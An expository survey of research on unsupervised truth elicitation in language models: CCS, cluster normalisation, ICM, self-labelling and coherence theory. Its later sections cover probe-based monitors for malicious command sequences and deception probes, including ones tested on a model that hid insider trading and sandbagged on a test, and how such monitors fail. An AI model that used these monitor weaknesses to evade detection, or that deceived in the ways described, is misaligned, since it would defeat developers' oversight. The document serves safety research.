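Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed on individual questions more often than two unrelated methods with the same accuracy would. Fry and colleagues showed that the answer CCS gives depends only on the difference between the two activations, because the bias b cancels out. In their tests, several other losses did about as well as CCS, and one did better by more than four points, though they had tuned it using labels.

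PCA and CCS are less different than they look, however. Let X and Y be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction, each averaging zero after the subtraction of the means. The spread of the differences is

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

where E means the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the texts lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when the two texts in a pair lie on opposite sides of zero, which corresponds to consistency. PCA looks for the direction with the largest spread, so it favours both properties without anyone having asked for them. Its success shows that the special loss is unnecessary, but not that consistency has no part in the result.

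In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) separated the two terms by training probes with only one of them. They used Llama-2-7B and five datasets on which CCS works well.

| Loss | Average accuracy, lowest and highest of the five datasets |
|---|---|
| Both terms | 87–100% |
| Confidence only | 81–100% |
| Consistency only | 60–70% |

The consistency term, which requires the probabilities of a statement and its opposite to add up to 1, contributed little by itself. Schouten and Bloem explain that a probe can be confident only if the activations spread out widely along its direction, so the confidence term pulls the probe towards the most prominent features. A probe can also easily be consistent by accident, because along a direction in which the activations hardly vary, every probability is close to 0.5 and any two add up to about 1.

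A probe's outputs are a poor guide to a model's confidence. Fry and colleagues compared probes on two parts of UnifiedQA, using the same reading-comprehension questions. The probe whose outputs looked much more confident was 52.3% accurate, while the other was 97.8% accurate.

Roger found that probes often overfitted their training questions. On new questions, they frequently gave both completions a high probability or both a low one. The loss sometimes exceeded 0.2, which is what a probe would get by giving every completion a probability of 0.4. Accuracy stayed high because the true completion still tended to get the higher probability. Burns did not think the overfitting mattered much, because the method needs no labels and researchers can therefore train it on the questions they want answered.

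### Twenty directions or one

Roger also tested whether CCS finds a unique direction by training a first probe, then a second whose direction had to be at right angles to the first, then a third at right angles to both, and so on up to twenty. On UnifiedQA, when the probes were trained on all the datasets together, accuracy fell only from 92% to 91% after the first step and declined slightly over the rest. Roger concluded that there were at least twenty candidates for the model's beliefs, and that choosing between them could be hard.

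Burns interpreted the result differently. Suppose every true statement has activations of (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one has (−1, −1, …, −1). Each coordinate then separates true from false perfectly, and the coordinates are at right angles to one another, even though the data contain only one distinction. Similarly, if twenty probes gave the same answers to every question, they would not conflict about what the model believes.

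One of Roger's tests supports this reading. Removing the single direction that joins the average true statement to the average false one reduced the accuracy of both CCS and labelled probes to about 50%. The twenty probes had therefore probably picked up the same distinction in different places. To find out whether a model has several truth-like features, researchers would need statements that those features would classify differently, such as common misconceptions or claims that only some people believe.

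### Removing features that both texts share

Both texts in a pair ended with the same word, so it is puzzling that "Banana" and "Shed" misled the probes. Laurito and colleagues' explanation is that the model may also represent a combined feature, which is 1 for "positive, Banana" and "negative, Shed" and 0 for the other two combinations.

| | "Positive" text | "Negative" text |
|---|---|---|
| Banana pair | 1 | 0 |
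| Shed pair | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Banana pair after subtraction | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Shed pair after subtraction | −0.5 | +0.5 |

After subtraction, the two texts in each pair are exact opposites along this feature. A probe that follows it has a low loss, and its answers depend only on the random word.

Their remedy, cluster normalisation, changes the step in which researchers subtract the means. They first average the two activations in each pair. Each pair contains one true and one false text, and one "positive" and one "negative", so these differences cancel out and the average reflects what the two texts have in common, including the random word. A clustering program groups the pairs by these averages, and the researchers subtract the means separately within each group. In the example, every "positive" text in the Banana group has the value 1, so subtracting the group's mean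 leaves 0 and removes the feature, while truth remains because it still varies within each group.

With random words in the prompts, cluster normalisation raised accuracy on Mistral-7B from 0.53 to about 0.77 for CCS and from 0.51 to 0.81 for PCA. A probe trained with labels reached 0.94. Cluster normalisation needs no labels, but it relies on each pair containing exactly one true text. Otherwise, truth would not cancel out of the average, and the program could sort the pairs by truth. Laurito and colleagues state that the method does not separate a model's knowledge from its simulation of somebody else's knowledge, which is the harder problem.

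Schouten and Bloem offer a way to notice when the pairs don't isolate a single feature. They look for directions along which the two texts in a pair are opposite, relative to how much the activations vary along those directions. Their method produces a ranked list of directions, each with a score. If the pairs isolate a single feature, the first score is well above the others. On datasets where CCS gave different results from different random starts, the scores were closer together.

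### Negation and context

If a direction represents truth, a probe that uses it should also work on negated statements and on statements whose truth depends on earlier text, but researchers have found problems with both.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes trained with labels on simple affirmative statements. In some early layers, these probes ranked almost every false negated statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on negated statements. A probe can thus look almost perfect on one kind of sentence while tracking something like "the fact mentioned here is correct", which differs from whether the sentence is true when the sentence contains "not".

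Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, built a check for this into the method. They write each claim in two opposed versions, one safe and one harmful, and complete both with "Yes" and "No", which makes four texts instead of two. Their contradiction index multiplies the probabilities that the probe gives the two "Yes" texts, does the same for the two "No" texts, and adds the results. If the probe gives the safe version 0.92 with "Yes" and 0.08 with "No", and the harmful version 0.14 and 0.86, the index is

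0.92 × 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.86 ≈ 0.20

If the probe gives "Yes" 0.85 for one version and 0.88 for the other, and "No" 0.15 and 0.12, the index is about 0.77, because the probe accepts both versions. As a control, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless marker "ttt". Scores got worse for models that had separated the two versions well, which suggests the meaning of the negation contributed to their original scores.

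Some of the pairs are not real opposites. One pair is "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". Someone could consistently reject both, for example by believing that few people of either sex lead well. A high index on such pairs may therefore reflect a reasonable view. These tests also compare harmful statements with safe ones, which is different from comparing false statements with true ones.

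*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) studied how context affects probes' truth ratings. After "Four children are playing in some water", for example, a probe should rate "The children are wet" as more likely to be true. The probes, some trained with labels and some without, generally responded to such premises. They also responded to irrelevant premises, and their ratings sometimes changed the wrong way. When the researchers shifted the model's representation of a premise along the truth direction, the position of the later statement often changed too. This suggests that the model uses these directions when it draws inferences.

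A probe could reasonably classify a statement by whether it is true in the world or by whether it follows from the preceding text. Suppose a text asserts that New York is not in the northern hemisphere, and then says that its shortest days are in June. The second statement is false, but it follows from the first. Schouten and colleagues note that no probe can meet both standards at once. The standards nearly always agree in a dataset of isolated facts, but they can disagree in a long answer, where an early mistake affects everything that follows.

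### Answers that have no opposite

All of these methods need two texts that differ as little as possible, except that exactly one is true. "Cats are mammals" can be paired with "Cats are not mammals", but a doctor's explanation of a treatment has no such counterpart.

Suppose an answer makes ten separate claims. Only one of the 1,024 possible combinations of true and false claims makes the answer wholly correct. Its strict negation is "at least one of these claims is false", which doesn't identify which claim to doubt. An answer that reverses all ten claims looks more like an opposite, but both answers contain mistakes in 1,022 of the 1,024 combinations. In those cases, the loss would push the probe to classify one of two flawed answers as true.

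Pairing the answer with a rival that somebody else has written causes a different problem, even with very short texts. The two may differ in some way that is more salient (more strongly represented in the activations) than which one is right. In COPA, each question offers two possible causes or effects of an event, one more plausible than the other. After a host serves dinner, for instance, the guests might be gracious or go hungry. CCS averaged only 59% on these questions with Llama-2-7B. Schouten and Bloem found that the strongest difference between the options was whether they described something good or bad. Their second-strongest direction picked the plausible option 70% of the time. Two long answers can differ in length, tone, structure and level of detail, any of which may be more salient than which one is right.

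Researchers can restore a strict pair by following the text with a question such as "Is this answer correct?" and adding "Yes" to one copy and "No" to the other. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) does this with single claims. The probe then has to extract a verdict on the whole answer from the activations at one point. Burns and colleagues caution that CCS works only if the model evaluates the truth of the text it is given. The position of that point also matters. When Roger added a remark such as "That's right!" after the answers, accuracy sometimes dropped sharply in the last layer of GPT-J, an older open model, but fell less a few layers earlier.

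The share of correct answers would also no longer be one half, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that unequal shares of correct and incorrect answers can stop CCS from finding truth. Many answers are partly right, so neither "Yes" nor "No" is entirely true of them.

Splitting a long answer into single claims gives each claim an opposite, but it does not help with what the answer leaves out. Every sentence in a doctor's explanation may be true even though the explanation omits a dangerous interaction with a drug the patient already takes. Because no sentence mentions that interaction, there is nothing to pair with a negation.

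## Labelling a dataset without an answer key by making the labels consistent

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) checks each statement only against its own negation, and many features besides truth pass that check. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter test that also compares labels across questions. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), labels every item in a dataset "true" or "false" and revises the labels until they are consistent with one another. Developers can then use these labels to prompt or train a model, as they would use an answer key.

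A base model, trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant, does the labelling. Every task becomes a list of claims. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, each claim is a worked solution. For TruthfulQA, it is one answer to a question. For Alpaca, a set of requests with two replies each, it is a statement that one reply is more helpful and harmless than the other. The prompt ends with "I think this Claim is", and the label is "True" or "False", depending on which the model assigns a higher probability as the next word.

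### Scoring and searching

ICM looks for the set of labels D with the highest score

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

The algorithm calculates mutual predictability, P(D), by hiding one label at a time, showing the model all the other labelled examples, and recording the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. P(D) is the sum of these logarithms. If the labels follow a rule that the model recognises, such as "the arithmetic is right", each label is easy to predict from the rest. For four labels that the model predicts with probability 0.9, the sum is 4 × ln 0.9 ≈ −0.42. If the model can only guess between two possible labels, each probability is 0.5 and the sum is 4 × ln 0.5 ≈ −2.77.

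I(D) is the number of pairs of labels that contradict each other, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Wen and colleagues started with α = 50. At that setting, one contradiction lowers the score only as much as a fall from 0.90 to 0.88 in the probability of a single label. It is therefore unsurprising that maximising the score left many contradictions in place, and that the researchers added a step to repair them. The search runs as follows:

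1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick an example, strongly favouring unlabelled ones that share a question with a labelled one. The search can also return to a labelled example and correct it.
3. Give the example whichever label the model finds more probable, given all the other labels.
4. If the new label contradicts another, try every consistent combination for the two and keep the one with the highest score.
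5. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls by Δ, keep the change with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.

T falls from 10 at the start to about 1.3 after 1,000 steps, so the chance that the search keeps a change that lowers the score by 5 points falls from 61% to 2%. Accepting some bad changes early on makes the search less likely to get stuck with a poor set of labels.

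### What the consistency rules contribute

For mathematics, the rule is that two different answers to the same problem cannot both be true. Suppose four solutions to the same sum give four different answers. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label them, but only 5 follow the rule, namely the four that mark a single solution true and the one that marks all four false. If one of the solutions is correct, a labelling drawn at random from the 16 gets half the labels right on average, while one drawn from the 5 gets 65% right, without anyone having to do the arithmetic. However, marking all four false also follows the rule, and it gets 75% right without identifying the correct answer.

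In a comparison, the claims "A is better" and "B is better" can be labelled true or false in four ways, two of which name exactly one winner. A rule that the claims cannot both be true would still allow both to be false. Wen and colleagues exclude that case in their worked example by requiring the two labels to differ, so the method cannot record a tie.

The example has four claims about harmlessness. Two compare lying with honesty, one in each order, and the other two do the same for cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Of the 16 possible labellings, 4 pick one winner in each comparison. Two of those favour either honesty and cheating or lying and correct code, so their labels predict each other poorly. The other two are mirror images, with honesty and correct code more harmless in one, and lying and cheating more harmless in the other. CCS cannot choose between mirror images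 like these. ICM can, because the claims contain the word "harmless" and the labels are ordinary words whose meaning the base model has already learned.

The rules also block the trivial solution of giving every example the same label, which makes each label easy to predict. When Wen and colleagues removed the rules, the search almost always reached this solution on Alpaca. It rarely did on TruthfulQA, where accuracy fell only moderately.

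Consistency rules are easy to write when each question comes with several candidate answers short enough to compare. In an addition problem, for example, two different sums cannot both be labelled correct. The same rule would fail for explanations of an illness, because two different explanations can both be right.

### Results with and without correct labels

Wen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 base models, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other tasks. In the fourth task, the model received two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the man's.

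| Task | Base model without examples | CCS | ICM labels | Labels for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Alpaca | 50% | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowd workers) |
| Author's gender | about 65% | not reported | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

On Alpaca, a model trained on ICM's labels predicted the majority vote of four people better than a model trained on human labels, each of which came from a single crowd worker. Neither model predicted the majority vote well. After correction for guessing, the scores were 0.36 with ICM's labels and 0.31 with the crowd workers' labels.

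The gender task was meant to represent work that a model does better than its supervisors. Five people averaged 60% on 100 pairs. With so few pairs, the sampling error is about ten points either way, which is too small to explain the 20-point gap between the people and the model.

ICM's mistakes also seem to do less harm than random ones. When Wen and colleagues randomly flipped enough correct labels to match ICM's accuracy, models prompted with those labels did worse than models prompted with ICM's. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's existing concept of the task better.

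The researchers also built a task that ICM could not solve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems, only one of which used the word "sun", and the researchers treated that poem as the better one. Given only the question of which poem was better, ICM labelled the pairs no more accurately than chance. The consistency rule held because every pair had exactly one right answer, but it could not reveal a preference that the model had no reason to associate with good poetry.

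*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". On 2,024 claims from Norm Bank, a collection of crowd workers' moral judgements, ICM's labels matched the workers' at least 81% of the time for all four models tested. ICM did worst at judging which of two experiences was more pleasant, where two of the models reached only 60%. Because the human labels used for comparison record common opinion, the results can't show whether ICM would find the truth when common opinion is wrong.

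Alizadeh and colleagues also tested whether models affirm the same human rights for 213 social identities. ICM failed to affirm the right in 4.1% of cases, compared with 12.0% for the base models. Because affirming the right is the correct response to every statement in that test, a method that tends to give all items the same label has an advantage, whatever the model has learned about rights.

### From comparisons to an assistant

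Wen and colleagues focus on classification because they expect reinforcement learning to extend the result to open-ended writing. If ICM can produce a good judge from two-way labels, that judge can reward a model's free-form answers.

The researchers tried this with Claude 4 Sonnet. Ordinary ICM has to fit all the labelled examples into one prompt, which is impossible when each runs to thousands of words. They therefore split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and used it to relabel the part left out. Within each group of competing claims, the program kept the model's most confident label and changed the others to be consistent with it.

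After labelling 5,000 comparisons in this way, the researchers trained one reward model on them and another on professional-quality human labels. They then used each reward model to train an assistant on mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored the two assistants about equally on average. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

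This is the most direct evidence that labels from a fixed format can support free-form work, though it is limited. Another reward model produced the final scores, so nobody independently established whether the answers were good. The reward model trained on human labels was also the more accurate of the two on average. An earlier summary, *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, June 2025), reported a clearer success, in which an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku outperformed its human-supervised counterpart. The revised paper instead reports the more mixed result with Claude 4 Sonnet.

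### How much simpler methods achieve

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM mattered. They measured how far each simpler method closed the gap between a model with no examples in its prompt and the same model with many correctly labelled examples. This measure is performance gap recovered, with the model without examples in place of the weak teacher.

The simplest method put two examples in the prompt and randomly labelled one true and the other false. It recovered 53–93% of the gap, depending on the dataset. Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, so they must help by showing the model what the task looks like and what form the verdict should take. On Alpaca, one example with a random label brought the model within a point of its accuracy with correct labels. On GSM8K, accuracy was about 61% with random labels and 68% with correct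 ones.

The next method added self-labelling, which uses the model's verdicts from one round as examples in the next round's prompt. Combined with consistency rules, this recovered 83–100% of the gap. With training instead of prompting, it recovered 91–99%.

To make the labels for each mathematics problem consistent, the program finds the solution that the model rates most likely to be true. It marks that solution true, along with any others that reach the same number, and marks the rest false. If the model rates no solution more likely true than false, the program marks them all false. Labelling then becomes largely a matter of choosing between solutions, which is easier for the model than judging each one separately.

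Shrivastava and colleagues enforced consistency only on the training labels, because a real problem may not come with rival answers. The finished model therefore had to judge an answer without comparing it to rivals, which makes the result more relevant to free-form work. However, the training data still needed several answers to each question.

Wen and colleagues called mutual predictability the most important term in their score. In a comment on the forum post announcing *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a researcher who mentored follow-up work reported becoming "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because self-labelling chooses each new label based on earlier ones and so tends to make labels predictable from one another, even though it never calculates P(D).

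Better prompts also shrink some of the gaps that ICM was meant to close. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the original prompts ended with a stray space. Llama models usually treat a space as part of the word that follows, so when a prompt ends with a space, they are more likely to continue with a number than a word. Given "The capital of France is " with a space at the end, the model continued with a distance from Spain instead of "Paris". Removing the space helped a little when the prompt had no examples and more when it had randomly labelled ones.

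On the gender task, their unaided model scored about 75%, ten points higher than Wen and colleagues had reported, and correct labels raised the score only to 78%. They are not sure why, though the prompt may be part of the reason. The model still outperformed people, but it needed little elicitation.

### Where the match with correct labels ends

These experiments used about 2,000 training examples. When Shrivastava and colleagues trained on about 30,000 examples from GSM8K and Alpaca, correct labels improved accuracy by roughly ten more points. The unsupervised methods mostly did not improve, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy, close to the chance baseline. Generating the labels once, instead of updating them during training, prevented this drop but gave no improvement over the smaller dataset.

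They did not test ICM itself at this size, so its labels might hold up better, but their explanation would apply to it too. A small set of labels mainly shows a model which of its existing abilities to use, while a large set can teach it something new. The first is much easier than the second with labels that come from the model's own judgement. Matching correct labels on 2,000 examples is therefore a weaker result than it sounds, because correct labels teach the model little at that size.

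Even the larger datasets had three convenient properties: labels were roughly balanced, every item had a definite answer, and no feature stood out more than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* later removed these conditions.

### The leak in TruthfulQA

According to the ICM paper, the method uses the same rule for TruthfulQA as for mathematics, that two different answers to a question cannot both be true. But TruthfulQA questions often have several correct answers in different words, so this rule would reject correct labellings. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the experiment used a different rule, built from the true labels. Two answers had to receive the same predicted label if their true labels matched, and opposite predicted labels if they did not.

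The rule sorts the answers into the right two groups but doesn't determine which group is correct. If a question has three correct and three incorrect answers, the rule narrows the 64 possible labellings to 2. The model then only has to label one of the six answers correctly to get all of them right.

One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are among the answers, and all four are false. A model may not label Saint Petersburg reliably, but it can probably label London false because London is a capital. The rule that these four answers share a label then requires the other three to be labelled false as well. Labelling all four true could also lower the predictability score, since only one city can be the biggest.

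Wen and colleagues worried that their results were too good to be true, so they copied the data into a new file without the labels and ran the algorithm again. This would not have removed the leak if the new file still recorded which answers belonged together.

The leak probably explains just part of the 90.9%, since accuracy fell only moderately when Wen and colleagues dropped the rule. The stylistic cues in TruthfulQA's answers, such as negation, could also make labels predict one another, so labels based partly on style could score well on mutual predictability.

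### Trouble repeating the search

Shrivastava and colleagues also ran ICM using its published code and settings that its creators confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then dropped to about 46% before the search had finished a batch of 256 examples. On the gender task, it peaked at about 65% and gradually fell to 60%. Other researchers told them about similar problems.

The search would produce better labels if it stopped when their accuracy peaked, but finding that point requires an answer key. The ICM figures in their comparison are therefore the ones Wen and colleagues published. A co-author of the original paper had replicated its findings with separate code and another model, so the method can work, but it seems less reliable than the published accuracies suggest.

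It is also slow because each step has to predict every existing label again, so the total work grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter Llama took hours on four high-end chips, while the self-labelling method labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

### A theory of why coherent labels might be correct

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, try to explain how a model can improve without feedback. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under the model:

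χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ given a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ given a₁ and a₂) + …

ICM's mutual predictability is similar to χ, but the model predicts each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. Without its minus sign, χ is the number of bits needed to write down the answers using the model's predictions, so the most coherent set of answers is the one that compresses best.

In one of their examples, a model assigns a probability of 0.30 to someone having mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 0.175 to mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries. Mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on burgers (0.35 against 0.30), and ketchup is more likely on fries, but mayonnaise on both is more probable than that combination, with a coherence of −1.74 compared with −2.51. Considering the answers together can therefore change the best guess for each one.

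In the theory, coherence acts as regularisation, a penalty on complicated explanations that keeps a learner from fitting accidents in its data. Suppose a learner has N correctly labelled examples and looks for answers that both fit them and compress well. With probability 1 − δ, its accuracy is at least

1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N], where G = −2χ* + log₂ e

and χ* is the coherence of the correct answers. If those answers take 100 bits to describe and δ is 0.05, the bound says nothing until N passes about 411. At N = 10,000 it guarantees about 80%. The shorter the correct answers are under the model's predictions, the better the guarantee, so the supervision comes largely from what the model learned in pretraining.

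Qiu and colleagues prove that the best starting model for a related bound is the one closest to the process that generated the data. They note that maximising a lower bound on accuracy does not guarantee the most accurate method, and they have not compared coherence with other kinds of regularisation. ICM also has no labelled examples of its task, and it is a conjecture that pretraining data can take their place, so that coherence alone is enough. The method can settle on a false set of answers if that set is more coherent than the truth.

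According to one paper, ICM is restricted to tasks with few possible responses, such as multiple choice, because predicting each answer from all the others takes too much computation. The paper's own algorithm instead repeatedly rewrites some of the answers based on the rest, which also works for free-form answers. It needs neither candidate answers nor true/false labels. In a test, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters wrote its own solutions to 100 GSM8K problems at a time. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, and from roughly 30% to 40% on separate test problems. However, Meta reports 44.4% for the same model on GSM8K with different prompts, so the procedure may mostly have recovered ability that the starting prompt failed to bring out.

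Free-form answers can also become coherent in ways unrelated to truth. In a setup that Qiu and colleagues describe as lightly cherry-picked, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly rewrote its answers to twelve scientific questions and four emotional prompts, such as a message from someone who had lost a job. Over 2,048 rounds, the scientific answers took on the style of the emotional ones, until an answer about photosynthesis included the phrase "infinite creativity of biochemical becoming".

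## Truth-finding without balanced pairs or short statements

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), internal coherence maximization (ICM) and their simpler relatives did well on datasets with balanced labels, definite answers and no feature that stood out more than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tests what happens when each of these conditions is removed. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026; summarised in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*) used Llama 3.1 base models, which had to judge each item without reasoning first. They tested both unsupervised methods and easy-to-hard generalisation, which trains a probe on easy questions with correct labels (here, which of two numbers is larger) in the hope that it will also work on hard ones.

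### A feature stronger than truth

In the first test, each GSM8K problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the model judged the claim that the first solution was more correct than the second. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy when the prompt added that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. Style changes had less effect, with most methods losing less than 5 points from extra punctuation in one solution and less than 2 from a change of tense.

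Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient than punctuation or tense, which fits what Farquhar and colleagues found with Alice's opinion. But a professor's answer is also reasonable evidence to someone who sees only one problem. It is uninformative here because the researchers assigned it at random, but the prompt doesn't reveal this. Cluster normalisation, the remedy that Laurito and colleagues had proposed for such features, hardly improved accuracy.

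Two datasets contain naturally occurring competing features. LIAR contains political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with labels for accuracy and political leaning that are unrelated to each other. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method except one type still matched the leaning labels better. On comments from a news site, most methods' answers matched toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness. A clearly stated question was therefore not enough to make the methods select the right feature.

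### AUROC

For the other two tests, Canavan and colleagues report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve shows how the detection rate (the share of targets caught) rises with the false-alarm rate as the threshold for raising an alarm falls. AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen correct item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

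AUROC therefore measures accuracy on a two-option test. In the signal detection model it equals Φ(d′/√2), the accuracy of a judge who sees one correct and one incorrect answer and has to pick the correct one. It needs no threshold and does not depend on how common correct answers are, which makes it useful for comparing methods across datasets, but anyone who wants to use the scores still has to choose a threshold.

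### Training sets with few wrong items, or none

Canavan and colleagues trained probes on GSM8K solutions while varying the share of correct ones from 0% to 100%. Compared with training on a balanced set, CCS and PCA did much worse when trained on only correct solutions, but as well or better when trained on only wrong ones.

The second result is surprising because subtracting the means should have removed the truth signal. If every solution is wrong, every text ending in "True" is false and every text ending in "False" is true, so subtracting each group's average removes the difference in truth along with the difference in final word. The probes must have used some variation that this explanation leaves out. For example, the model may identify some wrong solutions more confidently than others, but the researchers did not test an explanation.

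The other dataset, Ctrl-Z, resembles a real monitoring task. Each item is a sequence of ten computer commands that carries out an ordinary task, and some sequences also download and run a dummy piece of malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method had an AUROC above 0.75. Easy-to-hard generalisation does not use these training sequences, so their balance could not affect it. Its AUROC was 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. CCS had reached 0.75 with the smaller model when the training data was balanced.

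Label balance is only part of the problem, since Canavan and colleagues say that results were already poor with balanced labels because of salient features such as answer length. The dataset also has a flaw. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a method could score higher by recognising the weaker model's style.

Even a monitor with an AUROC of 0.87 would be hard to use where attacks are rare. In the signal detection model, that AUROC corresponds to a d′ of about 1.6, so a monitor that flags 1% of safe sequences catches about 23% of malicious ones. If 100 of 10,000 sequences are malicious, it raises about 122 alarms, of which about 23 are correct.

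### Questions with no true answer

For the third test, the researchers mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as the view that the law should treat the right to bear arms as part of personal liberty. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, wrong solutions low scores, and opinions something in between. They measured this as

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

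where G stands for the scores on mathematics, P for the scores on politics, Var for variance and μ for the mean. If both sets of scores have the same mean and spread, the result is 50%. It approaches 100% if the political scores all sit at the middle of the mathematics scores.

Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on mathematics. If the two means are equal, a score of 60% means the mathematics scores were only about 1.2 times as spread out as the political ones. Self-labelling, the simpler alternative to ICM, ended up labelling all politically liberal answers as correct.

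A figure can also be low because the method separates mathematics from politics, which increases the last term in the formula. Canavan and colleagues say that some of the worst results came from methods that had learned to separate the two subjects. The mixture made this easy because the two kinds of question look so different. Hard research questions mixed with slightly easier ones would be a fairer test.

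### Two attempted remedies

The researchers hoped that combining methods would help. One approach trained a probe on both the CCS loss and labelled easy questions, so that the labels could rule out irrelevant features. Another combined 128 or 256 probes, on the theory that one of them would track truth even if the strongest did not.

One way of weighting the probes, consensus weighting, adds them to a group one at a time, giving each a weight of 1 if it agrees with the existing group on more than half the items and −1 otherwise. The other way gives more weight to probes that do well on the easy questions. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on those questions gets about seven times the weight of one with 0.7.

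No combination of probes worked reliably. Only groups of PCA probes followed accuracy more than political leaning on LIAR, and they still picked up the competing feature in the news comments. Relying on consensus may also reinforce the original problem, because probes that respond to the same irrelevant feature will agree with one another.

Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, and they call some of their datasets unrealistic. They suggest using a weak classifier to roughly label the training set and then rebalancing it, though a salient feature could mislead the classifier too. They warn that a failure in real use could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no labels to check the results against.

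Their tests also keep much of the fixed format. Each item receives one truth score, and the researchers check it against a key, with the political opinions as a third category. The GSM8K test with the professor keeps the guarantee that exactly one of two solutions is right. As in the original CCS experiments, the researchers use labels to decide which end of an unsupervised probe's direction means "true". No item is a long answer that is partly right and partly wrong.

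### From short facts to conversations

Research on deception probes comes closer to dealing with free-form text. These probes read a model's activations while it talks to a user or carries out a task, and look for signs that it is saying something it believes to be false. Most are supervised, so they avoid some of the problems of CCS, but researchers often train them on short, artificial texts.

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is an influential example. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier paper's training pairs. Both texts in a pair contain the same statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", but one instructs the model to pretend to be honest and the other to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learns to identify which instruction the model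 received. It isn't given the last five tokens (words or pieces of words) of the statement, so it can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.

These are still matched pairs with balanced labels, but the two texts differ by an intention rather than a fact. The probe then had to detect a model that hid insider trading from its boss or deliberately did badly on a test. Natarajan and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.96 on such detection tasks.

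The same kind of probe was much less reliable on a wider range of material. Natarajan and colleagues trained it on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten sets of the model's own free-form answers. Its AUROC averaged 0.689. The highest score, 0.984, came from a set in which the model had been told to convince the user of something. The lowest, 0.374, came from a set in which the model often plays a role that gives it a reason to lie, such as a spokesperson for Boeing. In one example, the probe flagged a truthful answer, and the researchers suspect that it reacted to the model breaking its role. The probe also flagged harmless fiction.

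The wording of the training instructions explained 71% of the variation between 2,000 probes, far more than the choice of facts or layer. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best instruction for each test set after seeing the results, average AUROC rose to 0.797. The best single probe, chosen on a small validation set, averaged only 0.721. Probes trained on labelled examples from the test sets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore contained the distinction, but it was hard to find using other data.

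### Different lies in Liars' Bench

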